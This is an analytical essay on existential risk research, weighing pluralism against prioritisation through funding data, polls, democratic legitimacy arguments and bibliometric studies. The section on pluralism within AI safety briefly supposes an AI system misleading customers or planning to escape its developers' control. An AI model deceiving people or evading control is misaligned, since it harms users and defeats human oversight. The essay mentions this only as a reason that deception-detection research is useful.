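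A similar problem can arise with existential risk. With 10 million billion future lives at stake, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 million lives. Cremer and Kemp say that researchers usually avoid the problem by saying that the risk from AI is clearly high enough to deserve attention. Even if that is true, it doesn't help a funder decide what to do about much less likely threats.

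They propose a threshold or plausibility test that would let funders ignore such threats. They present it as a practical measure while theorists work on the puzzle, and accept that there are good reasons to take tiny probabilities seriously.

Any numerical threshold needs the kind of estimate that Cremer and Kemp distrust. Suppose a funder ignores risks below 1 in 100,000. AI passes easily on Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, but fails if titotal is right that the top estimate could be 50,000 times too high. The result also depends on how an analyst groups the risks. A 1 in 50,000 threat would pass as one item but fail if split into three equally likely ones.

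The threshold makes little difference to a donor dividing a budget among risks of the same outcome. A one-in-a-million risk would get about $740 of the $100 million under Ord's weights, so ignoring it would mainly reduce administrative work. The threshold matters much more when someone claims that an unlikely threat has far higher stakes than the others.

### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy has deliberately diversified since at least 2016, when Karnofsky described its policy of putting significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. A worldview here combines moral values with beliefs about facts and about how to handle uncertainty.

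Karnofsky began with the case against diversifying across worldviews. Investors diversify partly because losing everything would ruin them, but a foundation that bets on the wrong worldview loses only the good it could have done, so it could simply back its best guess. Giving guided by one worldview might also do far more good than giving guided by the others. Karnofsky estimated that if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, campaigns to free hens from cages did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as a top health charity, but that they did none if hens do not suffer in a way that matters.

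Karnofsky's main argument for splitting the money was diminishing returns. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others, and giving any worldview ten times the money does only twice the good. Putting everything into the best one achieves 10 units of good. An equal split achieves 5 units from the best and 1 from each of the other nine, or 14 in total. Putting everything into the best worldview does better than an equal split if it is more than nine times as good as the others, and Karnofsky accepted that his argument fails when one is better by orders of magnitude. Even then, an uneven split might do better than either extreme.

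Karnofsky also imagined people with different values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on everyone's causes. If a tenth of the money does half the good, the rich person gives up at most about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while the others gain a great deal.

Open Philanthropy hedged across worldviews without treating them all equally. In a 2018 update, it expected to recommend at least half of its available money for work that improves the long-term future, and it considered reducing global catastrophic risks among the most promising options.

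Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current version of the policy, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. Only one is mainly about catastrophes, so the policy is a precedent for hedging between existential risk and other good causes, but not a guide to dividing money among AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Within AI, the 2025 letter describes spreading funding across work that seems useful in many futures, rather than relying on a single theory of how to make AI go well. A pluralist about methods could welcome this even though all of that money goes to one risk.

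Coefficient Giving now relies most on the argument that there may be no common scale for comparing worldviews. It divides money according to how credible each worldview seems overall, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard. It also cites option value as a reason to work in several areas, since doing so keeps it able to expand in a new direction if its views change. It has no precise formula for the shares, and thinks smaller donors can reasonably focus on one area.

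This policy is in some tension with how the organisation describes its budgeting. In the letter, the chief executive, Alexander Berger, says it has tried to make the last dollar in each area do about the same amount of good, within causes and sometimes across them. Doing this across worldviews requires comparing a hen's suffering with a small reduction in extinction risk, and Coefficient Giving doubts anyone can make that comparison.

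The policy was still in use in 2026. Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge, while planning to expand its work on AI. Berger wrote in March that the organization still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". But nearly every fund's budget had grown, and Berger wanted staff to spend less time on small trade-offs and more on ambitious projects. Growth makes hedging easier to accept because one fund can expand without another shrinking, but money spent on a weaker option still achieves less than it would have on a better one.

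## Does taking in more viewpoints make the field's advice more legitimate?

Coefficient Giving can divide its money as it pleases, but a government that follows the field's ranking spends its citizens' taxes and may restrict what they do, so they can reasonably ask who drew up the ranking. Cremer and Kemp point out that researchers have sought influence over governments. By 2021, a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks, Boris Johnson had referred to Ord while prime minister, and a think tank was passing researchers' advice to the British government.

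Advice is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it as a basis for public decisions, even when they would have chosen differently. Legitimacy is separate from accuracy. Suppose one donor picks ten researchers, who correctly conclude that AI is the largest risk, and a government shuts down an industry on their advice. The workers who lose their jobs could fairly complain that nobody consulted them, even though the researchers were right. A referendum that ranked nuclear war first might be far more legitimate despite reaching the wrong answer.

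### The case for democracy

Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies to examine policies for reducing existential risk, and a wider pool of citizens to approve those policies. They take their idea of democracy from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who describes it as a process in which many people who think differently have equal power, discuss a question together and then combine their preferences, for example by majority vote.

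One of their reasons is that everyone's future is at stake. They see avoiding extinction as a communal project, so anyone who wants to exclude a view needs a compelling argument. This reason is purely about legitimacy, so it would still apply if public input did not improve the decisions.

They also think inclusive groups reason better, which is a claim about accuracy. Landemore argues that inclusive democracies make better choices, on average, than a wise few. Her argument builds on the Hong–Page result, which is a poor guide to risks that nobody can check. In the forum discussion of Cremer and Kemp's paper, a commenter who had written a doctoral thesis on democracy said that many such results assume voters don't share a bias. The commenter gave independent central banks as a case where keeping a decision away from voters seems to work better.

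Cremer and Kemp's remaining reason is that voters restrain extreme measures. They think ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future civilisation, whereas the techno-utopian approach could recommend it. They note that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and make war less likely. Surveys also find little public support for using nuclear weapons.

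This evidence comes mostly from harms that voters can see. A government that lets people starve can expect to lose the next election, but one that allows a project with a 1% chance of causing extinction will probably face no complaints, because 99 times out of 100 nothing happens.

### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp worry that fear of extinction could justify almost anything. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of using emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions came to support a large surveillance network. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

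They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers controlled for the severity and size of the disaster. This correlation may not be causal, because governments may use more of these provisions when a response is already going badly.

Their main example from within the field is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. The protections Bostrom suggests include constant surveillance, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones, and officers could send in drones or police.

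One forum commenter called this reading uncharitable, because Bostrom was describing what might be necessary if the hypothesis were true, and had discussed at length how despots could exploit such a system. Cremer replied that what matters is how readers take the idea. Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and had written a popular article advising influential readers that such changes might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. Both have a point, since Bostrom's argument is conditional, but a government that wants more surveillance can quote the conclusion without the condition.

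Another commenter objected that the worry applies to any view that puts one problem far above the rest. Someone who thinks factory farming is the worst thing in the world could also use that belief to excuse violence. Others pointed to longtermists' warnings against fanaticism, some from as early as 2008. Those warnings may influence people who read longtermist philosophy, but a frightened government would not have to follow them.

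It is unclear whether democracy would restrain the use of emergency powers. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance after the September 11 attacks. Cremer and Kemp rely on deliberation as well as elections, but deliberation takes time, and governments usually invoke emergency powers because they think they have no time. A deliberative assembly would probably help most before a crisis, by settling which powers a government may use and when they expire.

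### Should every view have equal influence?

Calling the field unrepresentative is a criticism only if it ought to be representative. One forum commenter doubted that it should be, arguing that people with a given moral view do best by their own standards if they have extra influence over whatever they care about most. Existential risk research is a tiny field, and longtermists care about it far more than most people do. People with other views have most of the influence nearly everywhere else. If each group specialises, it trades influence it values little for influence it values a lot.

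Another commenter replied that the arrangement fails when a policy has large effects on everyone. If longtermists seriously pursued global government or universal surveillance, other people could lose so much that they would need a say. The first commenter mostly agreed, but thought longtermists could not impose such policies because lawmaking in modern democracies involves many other groups.

The specialization argument supports having an unrepresentative research community much better than it supports letting that community set policy. Emergency powers let governments bypass the safeguard of ordinary lawmaking. People who care only about those alive today also have a great deal to lose from extinction, so they can't leave the issue to longtermists without putting their own interests at risk.

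The commenter with the doctorate raised the history of moral reform. A few hundred years ago, most people held abhorrent views about women, animals and people of other races. Benjamin Lay, who campaigned against slavery in the eighteenth century, presumably shouldn't have kept quiet just because the majority disagreed. But Lay was trying to persuade people, which Cremer and Kemp would allow. They object to a small group having privileged influence over decisions.

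A commenter named David defended much of their case but disagreed with applying it to grants. David thought that if funders needed a consensus or a majority, they could no longer back long shots or find neglected causes. AI safety was once such a cause. A donor can therefore reasonably fund research that most people would reject, but the case for public approval becomes stronger when the research turns into a recommendation to a government.

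### People who cannot vote yet

A commenter called Rubi complained that the paper did not mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democracy. Another commenter argued that views which neglect the far future are themselves undemocratic, because they favour a privileged current generation and leave everyone later without a voice. This commenter compared a longtermist field to the military governments that the Union set up in the South after the American Civil War, which were undemocratic in one sense but protected people whom the alternative would have excluded.

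The comparison with formerly enslaved people is imperfect, because they could tell others what they wanted and future people can't. Nobody can remove a researcher who claims to speak for future people and gets it wrong.

If future people had votes in proportion to their numbers, they would outvote the living on every question. On the low-end estimate of 10 million billion future people, the 8 billion alive today would have less than one vote in a million. An assembly could instead reserve, say, a tenth of its seats for delegates who argue on behalf of future people. This would keep future people from outvoting everyone else, but somebody alive today would have to choose the share and the delegates.

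Those delegates would probably want the assembly to give extinction more weight than a disaster from which humanity recovers. The interests of future people are a reason to care about extinction, but they don't show which hazard is most likely to cause it, so ranking AI first would still require evidence about AI.

Present voters may also care about later generations even without special seats to represent them. Cremer and Kemp cite early surveys on this, and the results depend on context and on how researchers frame the question.

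### Experts and equal votes

The commenter with the doctorate also asked whether the argument would apply to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors are disproportionately well-educated Western men, and whether a citizens' assembly with no expertise in climate science should replace it. Cremer answered that the paper never proposed replacing experts, and that many countries already run citizens' assemblies on climate change alongside the panel's work. David added that the panel is fairly democratic, since it works by consensus and represents many countries.

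The commenter partly conceded the point about the panel but still thought it "pretty hard to square a central role for expertise" with political equality. This difficulty is real when experts and citizens answer the same question, because either the experts decide and the citizens' votes count for little, or the citizens decide and can overrule the people who know most. The difficulty is much smaller when each group answers a different question. In a typical climate assembly, scientists explain how much warming to expect, and randomly selected citizens then discuss what to do about it.

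Cremer and Kemp report that people often become more concerned and readier to act after this kind of discussion. Climate assemblies have recommended policy changes across many sectors, as well as laws against ecocide. An assembly on AI would hear from experts who disagree far more about the basic danger than climate experts do, so its conclusions might depend heavily on who gave evidence.

### Would the public put AI lower?

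Some people fear that wider participation would draw attention away from the largest risks. The commenter with the doctorate predicted that if a global citizens' assembly controlled Open Philanthropy's money, funding for work on AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war would fall. This commenter argued that the typical person in the world is strongly religious and probably nationalist, and would be hard to persuade of longtermism. A commenter called James saw no connection between those beliefs and a view about which existential risks are most severe. James also thought that an assembly shouldn't be judged by whether it copied the present allocation, since that allocation might be wrong.

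Surveys give some evidence, although respondents have not heard from experts or discussed the question with anyone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults about AI and human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) described a poll that also asked about voters' priorities. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to pick the most likely causes of extinction.

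| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% said yes |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | The same voters | What are your top two issues? | 6% named AI |
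| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | What is most likely to cause human extinction? (up to three answers) | Nuclear war 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26% |

Far more people say they are concerned about a threat to survival than think extinction is likely. These answers are compatible because "concerned" can mean that an outcome seems probable or only that it would be terrible. The wording of the question also matters. In another YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, which is a more definite outcome than a potential threat.

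Concern is also a poor guide to priority. In the poll that Jain described, 25% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two issues, leaving about 2% who thought it likely and did name AI. So about one in fourteen of the people who expected extinction named AI, compared with roughly one in eighteen of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference.

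An AP-NORC survey before the November 2026 midterm elections also placed the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities.

These results suggest that voters would be reluctant to move money from healthcare to AI safety. They don't show how voters would divide a fixed budget between AI, pandemics and nuclear war, the choice that matters for the field's ranking. Someone who puts grocery prices first may still put AI above every other threat to human survival.

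The closest evidence on how the public compares nuclear war with pandemics is a YouGov survey in which respondents chose nuclear war more than twice as often. Ord, by contrast, thinks engineered pandemics are about thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. In an earlier YouGov survey on nine possible causes of extinction, AI ranked fifth for concern. Two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war, while a little over half were concerned about a pandemic or climate change.

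In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged, at 44%, among conservatives. A ranking based on the 2023 answers would already be out of date.

The prediction that public control would cut funding for nuclear risk therefore looks doubtful, at least in the United States. The surveys don't settle the question for AI. They also cover only about 4% of the world's population, while the prediction was about a global assembly.

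### What people want done about AI

Restricting AI needs much less public money than a large research programme, and Americans strongly support it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. More public influence might therefore reduce AI's share of research funding but still lead to stricter rules for AI companies.

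It might also change which dangers from AI come first. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate is for unaligned AI, which is closer to the minority's worry. A field that followed public opinion could keep AI at the top of its list and still move researchers from alignment to preventing misuse.

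Support for a particular measure depends heavily on which alternatives the question offers. A Quinnipiac University poll gave people four options for the pace of AI development. 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. A poll headline in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

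The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it is safe. In September 2026, the news site Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of over 1,300 likely voters backed a proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Many people who accept a pause when pollsters ask about it alone would probably choose a slowdown if offered one. A campaigner could truthfully cite either kind of result, which is a good reason to let an assembly compare the options.

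### Which decisions need the public?

The case for public input is clearest on questions of value. Definitions of existential risk already contain value judgements, and expertise in virology doesn't make a researcher a better judge of the worth of future generations than anyone else. In the earlier example with four invented hazards, whether AI or nuclear war ranked first depended on how many times worse extinction was judged to be than a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. A citizens' assembly could choose that multiple without voting on any probabilities. If it chose two, nuclear war would rank first, and if it chose ten, AI would.

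The public also has a strong claim to decide which measures are acceptable, because it will live under them. Researchers can estimate how much constant surveillance would reduce the risk from engineered pathogens, but they have no special knowledge of how much privacy people should give up for that reduction.

Probabilities are different, since a vote can't change how dangerous a pathogen is. Public estimates of extinction risk also change enormously when a pollster asks for odds instead of percentages. CSER's "Essential Principles" divides the work between scientists and the public in much the same way.

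Many people seem to want experts to have a large role. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, the top answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. A poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found little agreement about who should regulate AI, although eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so those leaders' signatures may give a warning about extinction little public authority.

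If experts estimate the probabilities, someone still has to choose the experts. Many of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had ties to effective altruism, and a different selection might have given different estimates. Citizens can't calculate the risk from AI, but they can insist on hearing from people outside the movement and ask why the estimates differ.

An assembly might not need to choose between the estimates. If its members would require independent safety tests whether the risk from AI is 1% or 10%, they can recommend the tests and leave the number to the researchers. But if they would accept a complete ban at 10% and not at 1%, the experts' disagreement matters, and the assembly has to decide how much evidence it wants before imposing a ban.

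## Has pluralism changed what the field works on?

Cremer and Kemp published their critique in 2021, and the pluralism statement followed two years later, so any loss of focus might already be visible. It could appear as a broader literature, less money for the top-ranked risks, or researchers being less able to say which risks are largest. These changes can occur separately, so a field that starts publishing on food security may still spend most of its money on AI and rank AI first.

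The literature has broadened, though much of that happened before the debate began. Funding for AI and biosecurity has grown enormously. Nobody seems to have measured whether researchers find it harder to state a ranking.

### Where the money went

In December 2021, Cremer and Kemp counted $332 million in grants across three categories in Open Philanthropy's database. AI had received 59% of the money, biosecurity 30%, and other projects on global catastrophic risks 11%. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reported more recent figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

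| Period | AI | Biosecurity | AI ÷ biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants up to December 2021 | $196m | $99m | 2.0 |
| 2024 | $168m | $30m | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351m | $65m | 5.4 |
| 2026 | Over $1bn expected for the year | Over $150m so far | Not comparable |

The first row adds up several years of giving, while the others cover one year each. The AI categories also differ, because the 2021 total included some grants unrelated to existential risk, and the recent figures cover technical safety, security and building up the field, which may leave out some policy work. But these differences are too small to hide the trend. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025 and nearly twice the 2021 running total.

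Running totals can be compared like for like only in biosecurity. The funder had given the field a total of $99 million as of 2021. By March 2026 the total was more than $260 million, according to a copy of the fund's description on Longterm Wiki.

AI has still pulled ahead, receiving about five and a half times as much money as biosecurity over 2024 and 2025 combined. A donor who split money between the two using Ord's estimates and assuming logarithmic returns would give AI only three times as much. This funder therefore favours AI more than Ord's estimates alone would suggest, though there may be good reasons for that, such as existing government spending on pandemics.

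Growth in the remaining category is less of a success for pluralists than it appears, because most of the money does not go to neglected hazards. The category had received $37 million by 2021, and Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* now puts the total for work outside the AI and biosecurity funds at more than $400 million. The fund pays for research fellowships, career support and networks such as effective altruism, and it still focuses mainly on advanced AI and bioengineering. Some of the growth may also come from relabelling. When the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, the site menu on its *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) listed forecasting and "capacity building" next to AI and biosecurity. None of these funds is dedicated to nuclear war or climate change.

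For Coefficient Giving, the prediction that the top-ranked risks would receive less money was badly wrong. AI might have received even more without the pluralists, but nothing in the organisation's account suggests this. It says it is limited mainly by staff time rather than money. If so, a new programme on ecological collapse would compete with AI mostly for grantmakers' hours.

Control of funding has hardly dispersed. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This has made decisions faster. For example, it took 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a single new organisation for alignment research.

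Some money comes from elsewhere. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a £27 million alignment research fund with partners including a Canadian government institute, charities, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund gives more organisations a say in AI research, but it doesn't move money away from AI. It is also tiny compared with a billion dollars a year.

### Two changes at institutions

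In 2025, two years after the pluralism statement, 80,000 Hours announced that it would narrow its focus to helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence go well. It thought this technology might arrive within a few years. It would keep its older material on other problems online.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. According to its closing notice, the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds starting in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The closure was a loss to both sides of the debate, since Bostrom and Cremer had both worked there.

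80,000 Hours was responding to progress in AI, and the institute's dispute was with its faculty, so neither event is evidence about the effects of pluralism.

### What researchers publish

The best evidence on the literature comes from Jehn and colleagues. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They then grouped the documents by shared references, giving more weight to rarely cited works. If 200 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, that shared reference adds 1/200 to the similarity score of any two of them, while a reference that only four documents cite adds 1/4.

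A computer program sorted the linked documents into clusters. The researchers then read titles and abstracts and removed the clusters on unrelated topics, such as the "existential risk" an illness poses to one patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, emerging biotechnologies, and the field's conceptual foundations.

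Work on foundations and governance made up a larger share of research between 2000 and 2010. Since then, research has spread more evenly across the clusters. Governance's share has steadily fallen, and a cluster on food security and resilience began in 2015, with studies of how to feed people if a volcanic eruption or nuclear war blocked the sun. The proportions have otherwise stayed fairly similar, with a little more variety in the last few years.

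AI has kept its place in the field, usually accounting for about a quarter of each year's publications, with climate change close behind. Jehn and colleagues found that essentially all the other clusters discuss AI too. A quarter of the roughly 150 documents from 2023 is nearly 40, several times the field's entire output in 2010. AI's true share is probably higher, because much technical work on AI safety appears on internet forums that OpenAlex doesn't cover.

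The timing makes it hard to credit or blame pluralists for the broader literature. Most of the broadening came before Cremer and Kemp's paper. The search took place less than eleven months after the 2023 statement, too soon for many papers inspired by the statement to have appeared.

The search results reflect the vocabulary researchers use as well as their interests. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and the researchers found nothing that examined conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. Yet a study they cite found that nuclear war made up 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the UN's digital library. People have studied nuclear war since 1945 and don't need the terms that Bostrom brought into use in the 2000s. Work on ecological collapse and asteroids is also scarce in the data, even though scientists have studied both for decades.

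Cremer and Kemp's paper fell outside the clusters because it shared too few references with the other documents. So did roughly half of the documents, which the researchers checked by hand. The paper may draw on a different literature, as Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to do, but missing reference lists in the database can also leave a paper outside the clusters.

The study contains a small test of one pluralist hope, that a wider range of people would bring a wider range of topics. Food security is one of the newer subjects in the data, yet about 85% of its authors are men, compared with 75% in the field as a whole, and a small group writes most of its papers. Only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters have close to equal numbers of men and women. A field can evidently take up a new subject without becoming more diverse in gender, although a more diverse group of researchers might have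 taken up other subjects.

The field's geography hasn't changed much either. Americans and British authors dominate, and authors in Germany, Australia and Canada contribute substantially, but very few authors work outside the rich countries of the OECD.

Jehn and colleagues recommend more research on topics other than AI, but say they do not want less on AI. They are not neutral in this dispute, since Kemp is a co-author. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, paid for the study.

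### Does one worry crowd out another?

Researchers and campaigners who worry about AI's present harms make the dilution argument in reverse. They think talk of extinction draws attention away from problems that already exist. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) examines a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warn that a focus on extinction may keep society from dealing with AI's present dangers.

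Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that extinction receives disproportionate weight because it makes headlines. As a result, they say, biased algorithms, invented "facts", misinformation, lost creative work and threats to privacy get too little attention. They also see a conflict of interest when technology executives lead the public debate on AI ethics, because their companies profit from AI.

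Their other complaint is that people who discuss extinction from AI are inconsistent, because they rarely mention nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. The critics assume these are at least as likely as AI to become existential threats, in which case it would be odd to halt AI while doing little about them. They offer no estimates to support that assumption, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament would have rejected it for nuclear weapons. The critics still favor prioritization, and want people to consider how big risks "compare, combine and rank relative to one another", which is close to what Baum and Barrett want from an integrated assessment.

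Jecker and colleagues have no data on attention, but they cite a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists about AI in research. In it, 69% thought AI tools could lead to more reliance on pattern recognition without understanding, and 58% thought results could entrench bias. The poll shows that scientists cared about immediate problems in the year of the best-known extinction warnings, which is in tension with the claim that concern about extinction had distracted people from those problems.

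In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw the public's attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. Each group read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style.

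Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
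|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
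| Impact, immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study they made people slightly more worried. Only the second study suggested distraction, with worry about immediate harms falling by 0.42, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not reappear in the larger third study. People in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

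*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but objects that Hoes, in announcing it, called the existential threat "sci-fi doom". The conclusion in that title is stronger than the evidence supports, since only one result in the table shows a clear rise in concern about immediate harm.

These experiments provide little evidence about how experts allocate budgets. Someone filling in a survey can give both extinction and misinformation a nine out of ten, but a foundation that spends more on one has less for the other. Rankings would be a closer match, and Hoes and Gilardi did collect some, but their published test of distraction uses ratings. Their participants also read five headlines in one sitting. If distraction happens when editors choose a front page or legislators choose which bill to debate, readers' answers a few minutes later wouldn't show it. And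 the fear that pluralism dilutes a ranking is about the opposite effect, that attention to many problems weakens concern about the largest.

Better evidence of crowding out among researchers comes from 2020, when the number of papers on pandemics rose while every other cluster in the bibliometric study shrank or stood still. The field's total output fell, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Jehn and colleagues suggest that people who normally worked on other catastrophic risks had turned to Covid-19. This implies that new topics can take time away from old ones, at least when a new problem is urgent and the field can't hire quickly. Research on food security seems to have grown more gradually, alongside a growing field, and AI kept its share.

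### Pluralism within AI safety

Some of the argument about breadth is now about AI itself. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which an advanced system abruptly destroys or cripples humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions interact and gradually push society past critical thresholds. The accumulative view applies the cascade argument to AI. If it is right, misinformation and insecure software may be early steps towards an existential catastrophe, and the choice between addressing present harms and preventing extinction is partly false.

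Balint Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh went further in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They object to treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk because doing so might put off researchers who come to safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the subject covers, and create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe the forecasts of extinction. They reviewed the mostly peer-reviewed literature and found much practical work on current systems, including ways to stop hostile inputs from fooling a model and to understand what happens inside one. They conclude that the field should adopt a pluralistic idea of safety.

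Their review is good evidence that AI safety is already broad, but weaker evidence that breadth reduces the risk of extinction, because counting papers on a problem doesn't show which ones would prevent a catastrophe. Some of this work addresses both everyday harms and extinction risk. A method for detecting deception, for example, would be useful whether a system was misleading a customer or planning to escape its developers' control. Other work, such as making hiring software fairer, probably does much less to reduce extinction risk, however valuable it is for other reasons.

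Someone who ranks AI first can accept this kind of pluralism without ranking it lower, but spending becomes harder to track. If "AI safety" includes everything from biased hiring to a hostile superintelligence, a donor could report record spending on it while giving less to address the danger for which AI was ranked first.

### Can researchers still state a ranking?

The signatories of the 2023 statement expected a plural field to converge more slowly on priorities. Explicit comparisons still appear. In *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the economists Noy and Uher (2022) compared AI, pandemics, solar flares and supervolcanoes, and judged that AI most likely posed the highest risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) covers what could kill everyone, how likely each cause is and how good the evidence is, partly to help decision-makers prioritise. Ó hÉigeartaigh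 also co-wrote the review of systemic risk by Arnscheidt and colleagues that year, so at least one researcher does both kinds of work.

A few publications can't show that ranking hasn't become harder, because people who doubt that the risks can be ranked won't publish rankings. Jehn and colleagues say that the lack of standard frameworks makes risks hard for policymakers to compare. That is a weakness, but there is no sign that the field had such frameworks before 2021 and then lost them. A better test would be to ask the same researchers to rank the same risks every few years and see whether they agreed less or refused more often. The 2022 tournament could be a starting point if someone repeated it.

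Even a clear change would be hard to attribute to pluralism, because so much else happened at the same time. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, between the critique and the statement. Coefficient Giving attributes its rapid growth to progress in AI, shorter timelines for transformative AI, and the prospect of new donors entering the field. Its original interest in AI also owed little to the balance of the academic literature. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes an informal investigation based on conversations with researchers and investors. Karnofsky credited an open letter and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with changing his view, and concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

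When one funder pays for fellowships, careers and new organisations, its priorities also affect what people publish a few years later. A steady share of papers on AI could therefore reflect researchers' considered judgement, the funder's preferences or both. Separating these influences would require comparing researchers who had adopted a pluralist reform with similar researchers who hadn't. Futerman suggested a lottery for proposals above a certain bar. A funder could use it to allocate half of its budget and compare what the two halves produced.
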